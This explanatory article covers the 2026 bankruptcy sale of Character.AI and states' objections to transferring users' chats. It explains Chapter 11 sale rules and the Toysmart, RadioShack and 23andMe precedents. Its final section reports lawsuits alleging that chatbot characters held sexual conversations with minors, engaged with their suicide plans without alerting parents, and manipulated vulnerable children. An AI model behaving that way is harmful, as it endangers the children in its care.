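# The attempt by 42 attorneys general to block the sale of Character.AI users' chats in bankruptcy (2026)

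## Character.AI and how assets are sold in Chapter 11

In November 2026, the attorneys general of 41 U.S. states and the District of Columbia asked a federal bankruptcy court in Delaware to reject the terms on which Character Technologies planned to sell its chatbot platform, Character.AI, along with users' accounts and saved chats. The proposed sale covered more than 21 million U.S. accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). An auction has since produced a winning bidder and terms that exclude under-18 accounts, but as of December 6 the court had not approved a sale and was due to hold the deciding hearing the next day, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

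### The company and what it stores

Former Google researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021. Users invent a character, give it a personality and can publish it for other people to talk to (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). A language model, a program that generates text in reply to text, writes the character's replies. The founders largely let users decide what the service was for, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*. Many people used it for company. They role-played, formed close bonds with their characters, or confided in ones that posed as therapists and doctors.

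Users talk with characters for weeks or months, and the company keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The product is designed this way because users who return to a character expect to find their old conversation. A buyer that dropped the archive could not offer existing users the same product.

*Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that a $150 million funding round in 2023, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, valued the company at $1 billion. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion, which Harrison Dupré calls a lifeline, for a license to the company's technology, and the founders returned to Google. *Character.AI to Settle State Lawsuits Over Teen Suicide After $2.7B Google Agreement* gives the same outline of the deal.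 Character Technologies kept the app and its users, and had to make money from them.

It did so through subscriptions and advertising. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) details the figures, which Colin Adams, the chief executive at the time of the bankruptcy, gave in a sworn declaration of October 13, 2026. Subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million in January 2024 and $2.8 million in August 2026. Advertising inside the app started in mid-2025 and grew from about $0.5 million that July to about $2.5 million in August 2026. Revenue that month was $5.3 million, and the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month on operations, which implies monthly costs of roughly $13 million to $14 million. Computing accounted for 45% of costs. If that share held in August, the company spent more on computing than it earned from subscriptions and advertising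 combined. Koebler writes that legal costs contributed to the collapse, but by the company's own account the business was unsustainable even without them.

Adams put the number of active users worldwide at about 12 million a month and their average time on the platform at about two hours a day. Rijo notes that the company counted about 163 million current and past users in another filing. More than nine in ten of those users were therefore no longer active, and someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 is unlikely to check the company's blog for a court notice about a sale of data.

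Until late 2025, minors could hold open-ended conversations with the characters on any subject. By then several families had sued the company over harm to their children. Starting in October 2025, the company restricted such chats for users under 18 over several months and eventually removed them, according to Adams's declaration. Giella quotes the company calling these "extraordinary steps" and describing them as more conservative, in many respects, than those of its peers. The change limited what minors could do from then on but did not clear the data already stored. A year later the states still counted more than 2.1 million minors' accounts among those for sale, and that count would miss any child who had given a false age at sign-up and whom the company never identified as a minor.

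The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) lists what the company holds on a user besides the text of the chats. Each chat is linked to the user's profile, an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection and often reveals a rough location), other metadata and potentially further location data. It is also linked to a risk score if the company had flagged the user. Unlike the other records, these scores are the company's own judgments about people. The platform has also let users upload pictures and audio clips and speak with characters aloud, so they may have given the company more than text.

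TechSpot notes that long, candid conversations are useful for training chatbots to sound human and hold users' attention, but that chats linked to an account are hard to anonymize. The archive is therefore valuable for much the same reasons that it is dangerous to share.

### From petition to closing

Chapter 11 of U.S. bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells its assets. Character Technologies filed its Chapter 11 petition on October 12, 2026, and the case went to Judge Brendan Shannon. Once a company files, it becomes the debtor, and its property forms an estate that it must manage for the benefit of its creditors. Most lawsuits and collection efforts against it stop. The app stayed in operation while the company looked for a buyer, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The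 company told the court that it had filed "to engage in value-maximizing transactions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

Under Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code, a debtor can keep selling subscriptions without notice or court approval, but it needs both to sell the business itself, because that sale is outside the ordinary course of business. Companies often prefer a Section 363 sale to a reorganization plan because a plan involves a creditor vote and takes longer, and a company losing $8 million a month has little time.

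The debtor then asks the court to approve bidding procedures, which are the rules for the sale. In a 2022 opinion in a crypto company's case, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York described one such motion, which sought a set of dates and deadlines, permission to pick one or more stalking horse bidders, and a form of notice. The Delaware court approved the procedures for Character.AI on November 4. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) lists deadlines of November 18 for objections and November 24 for bids, an auction on December 1, and a sale hearing on December 3 and 4, which was later moved to December 7 and 8. On the original schedule, even a closing in mid-December would have come less than a month and a half after the court approved the procedures.

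A stalking horse bidder signs a contract before the auction, which sets the minimum price others must beat and gives them a draft contract to work from. Character.AI's sale had two such bidders, each seeking different assets. Disney offered $20 million for a license to the company's technology, and Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed the same month it made its offer, bid $10 million for the platform and its user data. Smirks and Pangs signed on November 16 and owed a $1 million deposit by November 18, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Other bidders for the platform had eight days from that signing to the bid deadline. The wording of a stalking horse contract can matter as much as its price, since later bids tend to start from it. If the first contract transfers chat histories without conditions, a rival has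 little reason to add any.

The stalking horse pays lawyers and analysts to examine the business, and a competitor can then rely on that work and outbid it by a small margin. The break-up fee compensates the stalking horse if the assets go to someone else. If the fee on a $10 million bid were $300,000, a rival offer of $10.1 million would leave the estate with $9.8 million, less than the original offer. Bidding procedures therefore usually require the first competing bid to exceed the original by more than the fee. A large fee can also deter competitors entirely. In Delaware, a debtor has to show that the fee is necessary to preserve the value of the estate, a test that the federal appeals court for the region applied in the O'Brien Environmental Energy case in 1999. The U.S. Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, can contest these protections. The *United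 States Trustee's Objection to the Debtors' Motion* (2026), from the New Jersey case of Francesca's Acquisition, opposed a motion for bidding procedures and bid protections of this kind.

At the auction the debtor looks for the "higher or otherwise better" offer, which is not always the one with the most cash. In February 2026 an affiliate of the owner of America's Test Kitchen won the bankrupt recipe site Food52 with a bid valued at $9.9 million, beating a rival's $10.2 million in cash, according to Bloomberg Law's *America's Test Kitchen Owner Wins Auction for Recipe Site Food52* (2026). The rival became the backup bidder, which may buy the assets if the winner fails to close. Immersive Holdings LLC is the backup bidder for the Character.AI platform. In principle, the "higher or otherwise better" test lets a debtor count stronger privacy terms in a bidder's favor, but does not require it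 to.

After the auction, the judge must approve the sale before any assets are transferred. At the sale hearing, the debtor has to persuade the judge that it has a sound business reason to sell, that it ran a fair process and that the buyer acted in good faith. Under Character.AI's procedures, new objections after the auction could concern only how the debtor conducted it, any changes to a stalking horse contract and, if the winner had not been a stalking horse, the winner itself and its ability to perform. Smirks and Pangs was designated a stalking horse in November, which ruled out some later objections about who it was.

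Many objections are settled before the judge rules. A 2025 opinion from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York includes a typical example. The insurer Cigna objected on June 20 to a notice about the transfer of contracts, and a week later, three days before the sale hearing, the debtor's lawyer reported that the two sides had resolved the objection. Debtors often settle objections by writing the objector's condition into the proposed order.

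If the judge approves the sale, the judge issues a sale order. The order usually transfers the assets "free and clear", which means that old debts and claims attach to the sale money instead of following the assets to the buyer. It can also impose conditions, including conditions on user data, that bind the buyer in a way a press release does not. Money and assets change hands at the closing, which the company expects on or about December 31, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). An appeal after closing seldom helps, because under Section 363(m) a reversal does not undo a sale to a good-faith buyer unless the objector first obtained a stay. Anyone who wants limits on the data therefore has good reason to get them into the sale order.

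### Who is heard, and why price counts for so much

The sale money goes to creditors in an order set by the Bankruptcy Code. Secured lenders come first, up to the value of their collateral, then the costs of the bankruptcy and certain favored claims such as some wages and taxes, then everyone else. Shareholders receive whatever is left, which is usually nothing. A lower sale price reduces what some creditors recover, and the debtor's managers have a duty to get as much as they reasonably can. Creditors may object individually, and an official committee may also represent unsecured creditors, though Character Technologies had no such committee when it filed.

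How much of the price depends on the chats is disputed. TechSpot argues that, with the engineering talent and some intellectual property going to Disney, user data had become the main asset left for creditors. That is probably an overstatement, since the winning bid also covers the brand, the website, the apps and the AI models. The company denies that it is selling data to a data buyer, and says it is transferring a running service to a new operator, along with the accounts so that people can keep using them. Even on that description, a chat platform is worth more with its users' accounts than without them, and limits on what the buyer may do with the chats could lower the bids. Those limits would benefit users, most of whom the company owes no money, at the creditors' expense.

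Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, grants that a court would want to maximize the value of the assets before they degrade, but calls for a pause because the company may have had no legal right to collect or use some of the data behind them. That objection is harder to answer with a higher price, since creditors have no good claim to the proceeds of something the debtor was never entitled to sell.

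The U.S. Trustee may raise any issue in a Chapter 11 case and has no financial stake in the outcome. Smalley (2026) reported in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the office asked in late October for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on a proposed sale of personal data. Smalley also reported that the court can restrict or block a sale of user data.

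A state attorney general is a state's chief legal officer. Voters elect most of them. The office represents the state in court and enforces its laws, including those on consumer protection. The U.S. Attorney General is a separate official who runs the federal Justice Department. State attorneys general can have a role in a federal bankruptcy case because a Chapter 11 petition does not suspend state law. The debtor must still manage its property in line with valid state laws, and the halt on lawsuits that comes with a petition does not stop governments from enforcing their regulatory powers. A state can also be a creditor if the company owes it taxes or fines.

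The federal bankruptcy rules also let a state attorney general appear on behalf of consumer creditors if the court finds that this serves the public interest, although the attorney general cannot appeal under that rule. The rule fits Character.AI's users only loosely, because a person with a free account is not a creditor in the ordinary sense. A broader provision of the Bankruptcy Code gives any "party in interest" the right to be heard in a Chapter 11 case, and a state with consumer laws to enforce has a good argument that it qualifies.

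Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, and a bipartisan coalition of states filed a notice of their concerns on October 14, two days after the petition, according to *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (Nguyen, 2026). By late November they were challenging the terms of the platform sale, which would not have required a buyer to honor users' requests to delete their data, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). States had earlier intervened over customer data in the bankruptcy of 23andMe, a company that held its customers' genetic data. Arizona and other states filed *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025) in that case in June 2025.

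## How earlier bankruptcies treated customer data, 2000 to 2025

The rules that governed the sale of 23andMe's customer data, and now govern Character.AI's, go back to the failure of an online toy retailer in 2000.

### Toysmart, 2000 to 2001

Toysmart.com sold educational toys from Waltham, Massachusetts, and a Disney subsidiary owned 60% of it. The site collected customers' names, addresses, billing details, shopping preferences and family profiles, which included children's names and birthdates. From September 1999, Toysmart promised in its privacy policy that customers' information would "never be shared with a third party". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, quoted that promise when it sued the company.

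Toysmart announced on May 22, 2000, that it was closing and selling its assets, and it advertised the customer database in the Wall Street Journal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toysmart to Destroy Data, Be Paid*. TRUSTe, a nonprofit that licensed websites to display its privacy seal, alerted the FTC. Creditors filed a bankruptcy petition against the company on June 9, and on July 10 the FTC went to federal court to stop the sale of the data.

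The FTC relied on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. A company that promises never to share a list and then offers it for sale has misled the people on it. As the legal news service Out-Law pointed out, the United States had no equivalent of Europe's data protection laws, so the agency had to base its case on Toysmart's own promise. This approach depends on the company having promised something, so a retailer that had posted no policy would have been much harder to sue.

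The FTC and Toysmart settled on July 21, according to CNN Money's *FTC, Toysmart.com settle* (2000). Toysmart could sell the customer list only with the whole website, and only to what the FTC called a "Qualified Buyer", meaning a company in a related market that agreed to take over Toysmart's obligations to its customers. The buyer had to follow the existing privacy policy and get customers' active consent before putting their old data to a new use. If the bankruptcy court approved neither such a sale nor a reorganization plan within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the data. *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001) notes that the company did not have to notify customers of the transfer or let them block it.

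That omission split the FTC's commissioners, who approved the settlement by three votes to two. Sheila Anthony, who voted against it, thought a buyer's similarity to Toysmart was a poor substitute for asking customers. Orson Swindle, the other dissenter, opposed any sale, arguing that "'never' really means never". Even Mozelle Thompson, who voted in favor, urged any buyer to let customers opt out.

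The FTC handled some of the children's data separately. In its first complaint under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), it accused Toysmart of collecting names, email addresses and ages from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The settlement required the company to delete that information immediately, so no buyer could have received it. The deletion probably covered only a small part of what Toysmart held about children, because COPPA's rules had taken effect just a month before the company announced its closing and did not apply to birthdates that parents had entered in family profiles.

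State attorneys general took a stricter position than the FTC, arguing that even a sale to another toy seller would break the promise, according to InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*. The bankruptcy court declined to approve the settlement until it knew whether anyone wanted the list, and no buyer came forward. In January 2001 Buena Vista Internet Group, the Disney subsidiary that owned most of Toysmart, offered the estate $50,000 to have the list destroyed, or roughly 20 cents for each of the approximately 250,000 customers on it. Judge Carol Kenner accepted the payment but would not let Disney take possession of the data. She ordered Toysmart's lawyers to hold the list until they had resolved all claims against the company, then destroy it and confirm this in an affidavit.

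The qualified-buyer conditions therefore never applied to a sale of Toysmart's own list, but they became the usual template for later sales that conflict with a privacy policy, as *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019) describes.

### What Congress added in 2005

Senator Patrick Leahy cited Toysmart when he proposed changing the Bankruptcy Code. *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*, a note in the Harvard Law Review, quotes his objection that failed companies could put their customer lists up for sale "without any privacy considerations". According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the amendment he wrote with Senator Orrin Hatch was in a 2001 Senate bill and became law as part of the Bankruptcy Abuse Prevention and Consumer Protection Act of 2005. The act changed section 363, created the consumer privacy ombudsman in section 332 and defined personally identifiable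 information in section 101(41A).

The 2005 law added an exception to the debtor's power to sell assets under section 363(b)(1) (govinfo, *Title 11—Bankruptcy*). The exception applies if the debtor has told individuals about a policy "prohibiting the transfer of personally identifiable information" to unaffiliated persons and that policy is in effect on the day the case begins.

This trigger is easy to avoid. A company with no privacy policy falls outside the exception, and a company whose policy says that customer data may go to whoever buys the business is unlikely to trigger it. Because the statute refers to the policy in effect on the filing date, a company can arguably loosen its policy shortly before it files and have the court apply the new version. Christopher Bradley called this "an invitation for mischief" in *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts* (2023).

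A debtor that falls within the exception can still sell the data in two ways. Under subparagraph (A), it can show that the sale is consistent with its policy. A policy can prohibit most transfers, which triggers the exception, and still allow a sale of the whole business. Under subparagraph (B), the court can approve a sale that breaks the policy after an ombudsman is appointed and a hearing is held. The judge must consider "the facts, circumstances, and conditions" of the sale and find that no one has shown that it would violate law outside the Bankruptcy Code. The judge can therefore approve the sale without finding that it is legal, unless someone else shows that it is illegal, and in practice that job often falls to the states.

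Toysmart's promise never to share customer data would have triggered this exception, but a judge could still have approved the sale. Congress gave customers an independent expert and a hearing, much less protection than Swindle had wanted.

Section 332, as reproduced in Justia's *Consumer privacy ombudsman* (2020), requires the court to order the U.S. Trustee to appoint a disinterested person as ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. The ombudsman can speak at the hearing and report to the court on the debtor's privacy policy, what consumers stand to lose or gain, and alternatives that would reduce the harm. The ombudsman's recommendations do not bind the judge. FindLaw's *Consumer privacy ombudsman* adds that the ombudsman must not disclose the personal information involved.

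*Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* criticizes how the ombudsman system has worked. About 33 people have served as ombudsmen, and the seven busiest account for roughly two-thirds of the cases. Between 2005 and mid-2020 their median fee was $13,876, paid by the estate. Their reports often copy passages from earlier ones and recommend the Toysmart conditions. The ombudsman in the Chrysler bankruptcy, one of the fastest on record, mostly recommended following the existing policy and letting customers opt out of marketing. About a month later, the same ombudsman reused parts of that report in the General Motors bankruptcy.

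Buyers resist more demanding recommendations. When Barnes & Noble bought the customer data of Borders, a bankrupt bookseller, the ombudsman proposed asking customers to opt in before certain records were transferred. Barnes & Noble replied that this and other proposals "would destroy the value of the transaction", because most customers would never answer the email. They probably wouldn't have, and this is the main practical objection to opt-in consent. It is also an odd defense of the sale, since it assumes that the data is valuable only if no one has to ask customers for permission.

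### Whether a chat counts as personally identifiable information

The 2005 restriction protects only personally identifiable information, as defined in section 101(41A). Six items count by themselves if a person gave them to the debtor to obtain a product or service for personal, family or household use: a name, a home address, an email or other electronic address, a home telephone number, a Social Security number and a credit card number. A birth date counts only if it is connected to one of those items. The same condition applies to any other information about an identified person that, if disclosed, "will result in contacting or identifying" that person.

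The text of a chat is not on the list, so it has to qualify under the last clause. Suppose a user signs up with an email address and tells a chatbot about an eating disorder. The chat is connected to the email address, as the definition requires, but the clause also requires that disclosing it "will" result in someone identifying the user, which is a stricter test than "could". If a court considers the whole record, the chat would meet that test, because the email address comes with it. If a court considers only the words, the chat might qualify if the user named her school and her sister, but might not if she was more guarded.

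A court has good reason to prefer the first reading, since the second would protect the email address but not the confession. But the definition depends on whether information identifies someone, not on how sensitive it is. The list is also dated. It includes a telephone at a person's home but not mobile phones, and it leaves unclear whether an IP address is an electronic address.

The 23andMe case offers some support for a broad reading of "personally identifiable information". The judge wrote that the company's electronic records, which included DNA results as well as names and email addresses, "certainly" qualified. But he did not analyze the definition or consider the DNA results separately from the accounts. Doubt about the definition would matter most if a chatbot company removed names and email addresses from its archive and offered the remaining text to someone else, for example to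 train another AI model. The company could then argue that section 363(b)(1) no longer applied, even if a determined reader could still work out who had written many of the chats.

### RadioShack, 2015

RadioShack, an electronics chain, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on February 5, 2015. In a deposition that March, a company representative said the chain held personal data on 117 million consumers, according to Carlton Fields' *RadioShack's Consumer Data*. CIO's *RadioShack, US states reach agreement on sale of customer data* describes the 117 million as customer records, including those of business customers, so the number of people was probably lower.

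Texas objected to the sale of RadioShack's customer data, and Oregon, Pennsylvania and Tennessee formally joined the objection. They argued that a sale would violate RadioShack's privacy policies and therefore state consumer protection law, according to Hogan Lovells' *State AGs Demand Changes to Bankrupt Radio Shack's Use of Customer Data*. The FTC had made the same argument in Toysmart, but the states made it under their own statutes. CBS News' *RadioShack agrees to mediation over sale of customer data* reported that the states also complained that RadioShack had not adequately described what it was selling. More than thirty other attorneys general wrote in support, and the Texas Attorney General counted 38 states in the coalition.

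RadioShack had already taken the data out of an earlier sale, in which General Wireless, a subsidiary of RadioShack's largest shareholder, bought 1,750 stores. In May it included the data in a second auction with its brand and other intellectual property, and General Wireless won again. The $26.2 million sale still needed the court's approval. The states, RadioShack and General Wireless entered mediation on May 14 instead of litigating over the privacy policy. A consumer privacy ombudsman took part, and the three sides reached an agreement within a week.

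General Wireless could take no more than 67 million of the 117 million customer files, and RadioShack had to destroy the rest, according to the New York attorney general's announcement, reproduced in *NYS announces agreement to protect consumer data in RadioShack bankruptcy*. General Wireless received no credit or debit card numbers, Social Security numbers, dates of birth or telephone numbers. Of RadioShack's roughly 8.5 million email addresses, it could keep only those that were collected in the previous two years and belonged to customers who had asked for product information, according to the Texas announcement, as reported in the Southeast Texas Record's *Texas-led collation reaches agreement with RadioShack in consumer privacy case*. Anyone who received a mailing from General Wireless could opt out of more. The company remained bound by RadioShack's privacy policy and could not pass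 the data to anyone else, including Sprint, which was sharing its stores.

Texas said that RadioShack would destroy the "overwhelming bulk" of the data, while West Virginia's attorney general said nearly half, according to the West Virginia Record's *AG announces Radio Shack privacy settlement*. West Virginia's description fits the number of files to be destroyed, 50 million of 117 million, or about 43%. Texas may have been counting the separate pieces of information in each file.

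Even that 43% may overstate what the buyer gave up. Before the mediation, RadioShack was offering 65 million complete files of names and addresses, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *RadioShack Agrees to Mediation with Attorneys General*, so a cap of 67 million files could have left that mailing list almost intact. The states' clearer gains were the limits on email addresses, the exclusion of the most sensitive details and the ban on resale. Still, they won these terms after only a few days of mediation, without a ruling that RadioShack's policy barred the sale.

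### 23andMe, 2025

Customers of 23andMe mailed in a saliva sample and received a report on their ancestry and health risks. More than 80% of them also agreed to let medical researchers use their data with their identities removed. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, still facing legal claims over a 2023 breach in which hackers obtained the personal data of about 7 million customers. *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, the June 2025 opinion in which the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale, put the number of customers at about 13 million, while OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025) put it at more than 15 million. The 1.9 million or so people who deleted their accounts during the case may explain most of the difference.

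Unlike Toysmart, 23andMe had warned customers in every version of its privacy statement since 2007 that their information could be sold along with the business. Each version also said that the statement would still apply under the new owner. In 2022 the company added the word "bankruptcy". Elsewhere on its website, it told customers that they controlled their genetic data. The chairman of the FTC wrote a letter insisting that the buyer keep the company's privacy promises, but those promises included the warning about a sale.

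Bidding at the May auction opened at $52 million. Regeneron, a drug company, won with $256 million, ahead of a $146 million bid from TTAM Research Institute. TTAM was a nonprofit that Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up to buy the company. TTAM then offered $305 million. The court allowed a final round of bidding on June 13, and Regeneron did not raise its bid.

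On June 9, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued 23andMe in the bankruptcy court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *US states and DC filed lawsuit against 23andMe*. They asked for a ruling on whether the company could transfer genetic data without each customer's express, informed consent. The states did not oppose every sale but wanted customers to consent first, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *States take legal action as 23andMe attempts to sell customer genetic information*. The Oregon Department of Justice acknowledged in *Oregon in Multi-State Legal Fight to Protect Genetic Information* that requiring consent might make the data impossible to sell.

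The ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, filed his report two days later. It ran to more than 200 pages, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025), and was not one of the copied reports that critics complain about. Richards could not say with certainty that the sale was consistent with 23andMe's privacy policies, and he could not rule out that it would violate state genetic-privacy laws. He recommended that the company get separate consent from each customer before transferring any data. Failing that, the buyer could hold the data but use each customer's data only after that customer agreed. His weakest option was to notify customers of the sale and remind them that they could delete their data.

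Many of the objecting states settled before or during the sale hearing. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to oppose the sale, and on June 27 Judge Brian Walsh ruled against them. His opinion explains the 2005 law more fully than anything in Toysmart or RadioShack, and parts of it help the states.

23andMe and TTAM had argued that a debtor whose privacy policy allowed a sale could ignore state restrictions on it, because subparagraph (B) mentions other law and subparagraph (A) does not. Walsh disagreed. He read the 2005 exception as an additional limit on a debtor's power to sell, so satisfying it did not excuse the debtor from other legal requirements. Under the companies' reading, a company with a partly restrictive policy could ignore state law, while a company with no policy would still have to obey it. Walsh also gave the example of a hypothetical state law against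 selling customer data to convicted identity thieves, which the companies' reading would have overridden.

That part of the ruling does not bind the Delaware court handling Character.AI's case. But Walsh relied in part on a 1997 decision by the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. That decision held that bankruptcy law did not override a state's ban on selling certain legal claims. States therefore have some authority to cite if they make a similar argument in Delaware.

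Walsh sided with the company on the privacy policy. Richards had argued that the relevant policy could depend on when each customer signed up, and should include promises made elsewhere on the website. Walsh thought this would defeat the provision's main purpose, which is to let a court decide quickly whether it has to appoint an ombudsman, so he looked only at the formal policy in effect on the filing date. He accepted that a company might rewrite its policy just before filing, but thought the damage would be limited because state law would still apply and a judge could appoint an ombudsman anyway. State law would not help, however, in a state with no law covering the data.

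The five states did have such laws for genetic data, which generally required a testing company to get a customer's separate express consent before transferring the data to another "person" or, in California, a "third party". The deal avoided this requirement by having 23andMe first move its assets, including the data, to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh held that a company's own subsidiary was not another person or third party for this purpose, and that the laws did not restrict the sale of a company's shares. The states replied that the two steps had the same effect as a direct sale, which would have required consent. Walsh conceded that this argument was not "preposterous", and it is the most serious objection to his ruling. If other courts followed his reasoning, a seller could avoid many consent laws by creating a subsidiary first.

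The companies could also have used a reorganization plan to make TTAM the owner of 23andMe itself, which weakened the states' position because the data would never have changed hands. A plan would have cost the estate perhaps $20 million, and the extra privacy protections that TTAM had agreed to would not have applied. Walsh declined to require opt-in consent partly because he expected the companies to switch to a plan if he did. He also worried that the sale might not close at the agreed price, and he thought little would change for customers, who would be dealing with "the same business, the same employees, familiar leaders" and the same privacy policy.

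Much of this depended on who the buyer was. Walsh called the deal a sale of customer data "only in a technical sense", which would be hard to say of a purchase by an unrelated company with its own plans for the data. Unusually, most of the creditors were current or former customers with claims over the 2023 breach. A higher price therefore helped many of the people whose privacy was at stake, but most of Character.AI's users have no such claim.

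TTAM adopted 23andMe's privacy policy and agreed to permanently keep customers' rights to delete their data and withdraw from research. It promised not to share personal information with insurers and accepted limits on selling or merging the business later. It also agreed to give customers two years of identity-theft monitoring and planned to form a privacy advisory board within 90 days of closing. Customers would receive an email about their right to delete their data at least two days before the closing. This form of notice was close to the weakest option in Richards's report.

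California tried to stop the sale from closing while it appealed. A federal district court granted a short delay but refused to extend it beyond one more day, and the appeals court rejected the state's emergency request, according to White and Williams' *23andMe Sale Update*. The sale then closed.

### The three cases and Character.AI

No judge in these cases blocked a sale because of what the company had promised its customers. Toysmart's list went unsold for lack of a buyer, and Disney paid to end the matter. RadioShack and the states settled. The only judge to rule on the states' objections, in 23andMe, overruled them. Officials won real limits, but mostly by negotiating while the seller needed to close quickly. The exception was the data Toysmart had collected from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which the FTC did not allow the company to sell.

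| | Toysmart (2000–2001) | RadioShack (2015) | 23andMe (2025) | Character.AI (at filing, October 12, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Promise** | Never to share customer data with a third party | Privacy policies that the states said ruled out a sale | Data could be sold with the business, and the policy would still apply | Governed by the privacy policy in effect that day |
| **Data** | Records of about 250,000 customers, with some children's names and birthdates | About 117 million customer records | Genetic and account data of about 13 million customers | Saved chats linked to user accounts, some of them minors' |
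| **Buyer** | None; a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed | General Wireless, a subsidiary of the largest shareholder | TTAM, a nonprofit led by the co-founder, for $305 million | None yet for the platform |
| **Final terms** | Lawyers to hold the list until claims were resolved, then destroy it | At most 67 million files transferred, without card, Social Security or phone numbers; no resale | Same privacy policy, permanent deletion rights, no sharing with insurers; no opt-in consent | None yet |

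## What the chats contain and what was known about harm to minors, 2024 to September 2026

Character.AI's archive contains email addresses and whatever each account holder told a chatbot over weeks or months, whereas RadioShack's customer files consisted mostly of names, postal addresses and email addresses.

### Why a chat log reveals more than a customer list

Court filings and tests of the platform describe chats about sex, self-harm, suicide, eating disorders, illness and family conflict. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of nonprofit consumer groups, added religion, political beliefs and money worries in a November 2026 letter to the bankruptcy judge (Rijo 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*).

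The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI cites two surveys. In one, by the Center for Democracy & Technology, 38% of students agreed that it is easier to talk to a chatbot than to a parent. In the other, by Common Sense Media, 12% of teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Both surveys covered AI products in general, so they give only a rough idea of how Character.AI's younger users behaved.

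Removing names from the chats would not make them anonymous. State attorneys general told the bankruptcy court in October 2026 that a chat history can contain enough about a person's job, living arrangements and location to identify them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company also held device identifiers, behavioral data and, for subscribers, payment information. Users cannot cancel a leaked description of an eating disorder the way they can cancel a stolen card. The chats also describe people who never signed up, such as a parent whose drinking a teenager wrote about.

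The chats are also easy to misread. Many users were role-playing, so a stranger reading a violent or sexual scene often can't tell whether the user was confessing something, asking for help or making up a story. The risk scores the company attached to some accounts could be wrong for the same reason.

### The family lawsuits

Much of what the public knows about minors' chats comes from parents who sued. On October 22, 2024, Megan Garcia filed the first wrongful death suit against Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14. Garcia alleged that Sewell became withdrawn within a month or two of joining the platform and began having trouble at school. Characters modeled on a television series had sexual conversations with him, and he wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. He told that character about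 his suicidal thoughts and was messaging it just before he died.

Two families sued in Texas that December. One alleged that their teenage son had begun to harm himself after using the app, and the other that the app had exposed their young daughter to sexual content. The complaint also named the founders, Google and its parent company, Alphabet, as defendants. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the states later attached the complaint to their first filing in the bankruptcy.

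Three more suits followed in September 2025, two in Colorado and one in New York. One of the Colorado suits was brought by the parents of Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide in November 2023 at age 13, several months before Sewell. They alleged that characters had sexual conversations with her and that she told one of them about her suicide plans. *60 Minutes* later reported that she had said she intended to kill herself 55 times, and that the app never notified her parents. The other two suits were on behalf of children who survived.

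The messages quoted in these complaints are good evidence of what the characters wrote to children, but weaker evidence that the chats caused a death, because the families' lawyers chose the excerpts and a teenager may turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer whose firm announced the September suits, said that the developers "knowingly designed chatbots to mimic human relationships" and manipulate vulnerable children, according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2025*. The company probably would not have disputed the claim about mimicry, since it told users on its help page that characters were "good at pretending to be real", but the families would have had to prove that the developers knowingly designed the chatbots to manipulate vulnerable children.

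No jury heard the evidence. In May 2025 the Florida judge allowed most of Garcia's case to proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The company asked to appeal immediately, arguing that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what a chatbot generates, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025).

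News broke on January 7, 2026, that Character.AI had agreed to settle five family lawsuits, including the Setzer and Peralta cases (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026, *No license required*). Google joined the settlement, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. The parties did not immediately publish the terms, so outsiders could not tell whether they covered the stored chats. The settlement did not resolve whether the product was defective or had contributed to the deaths.

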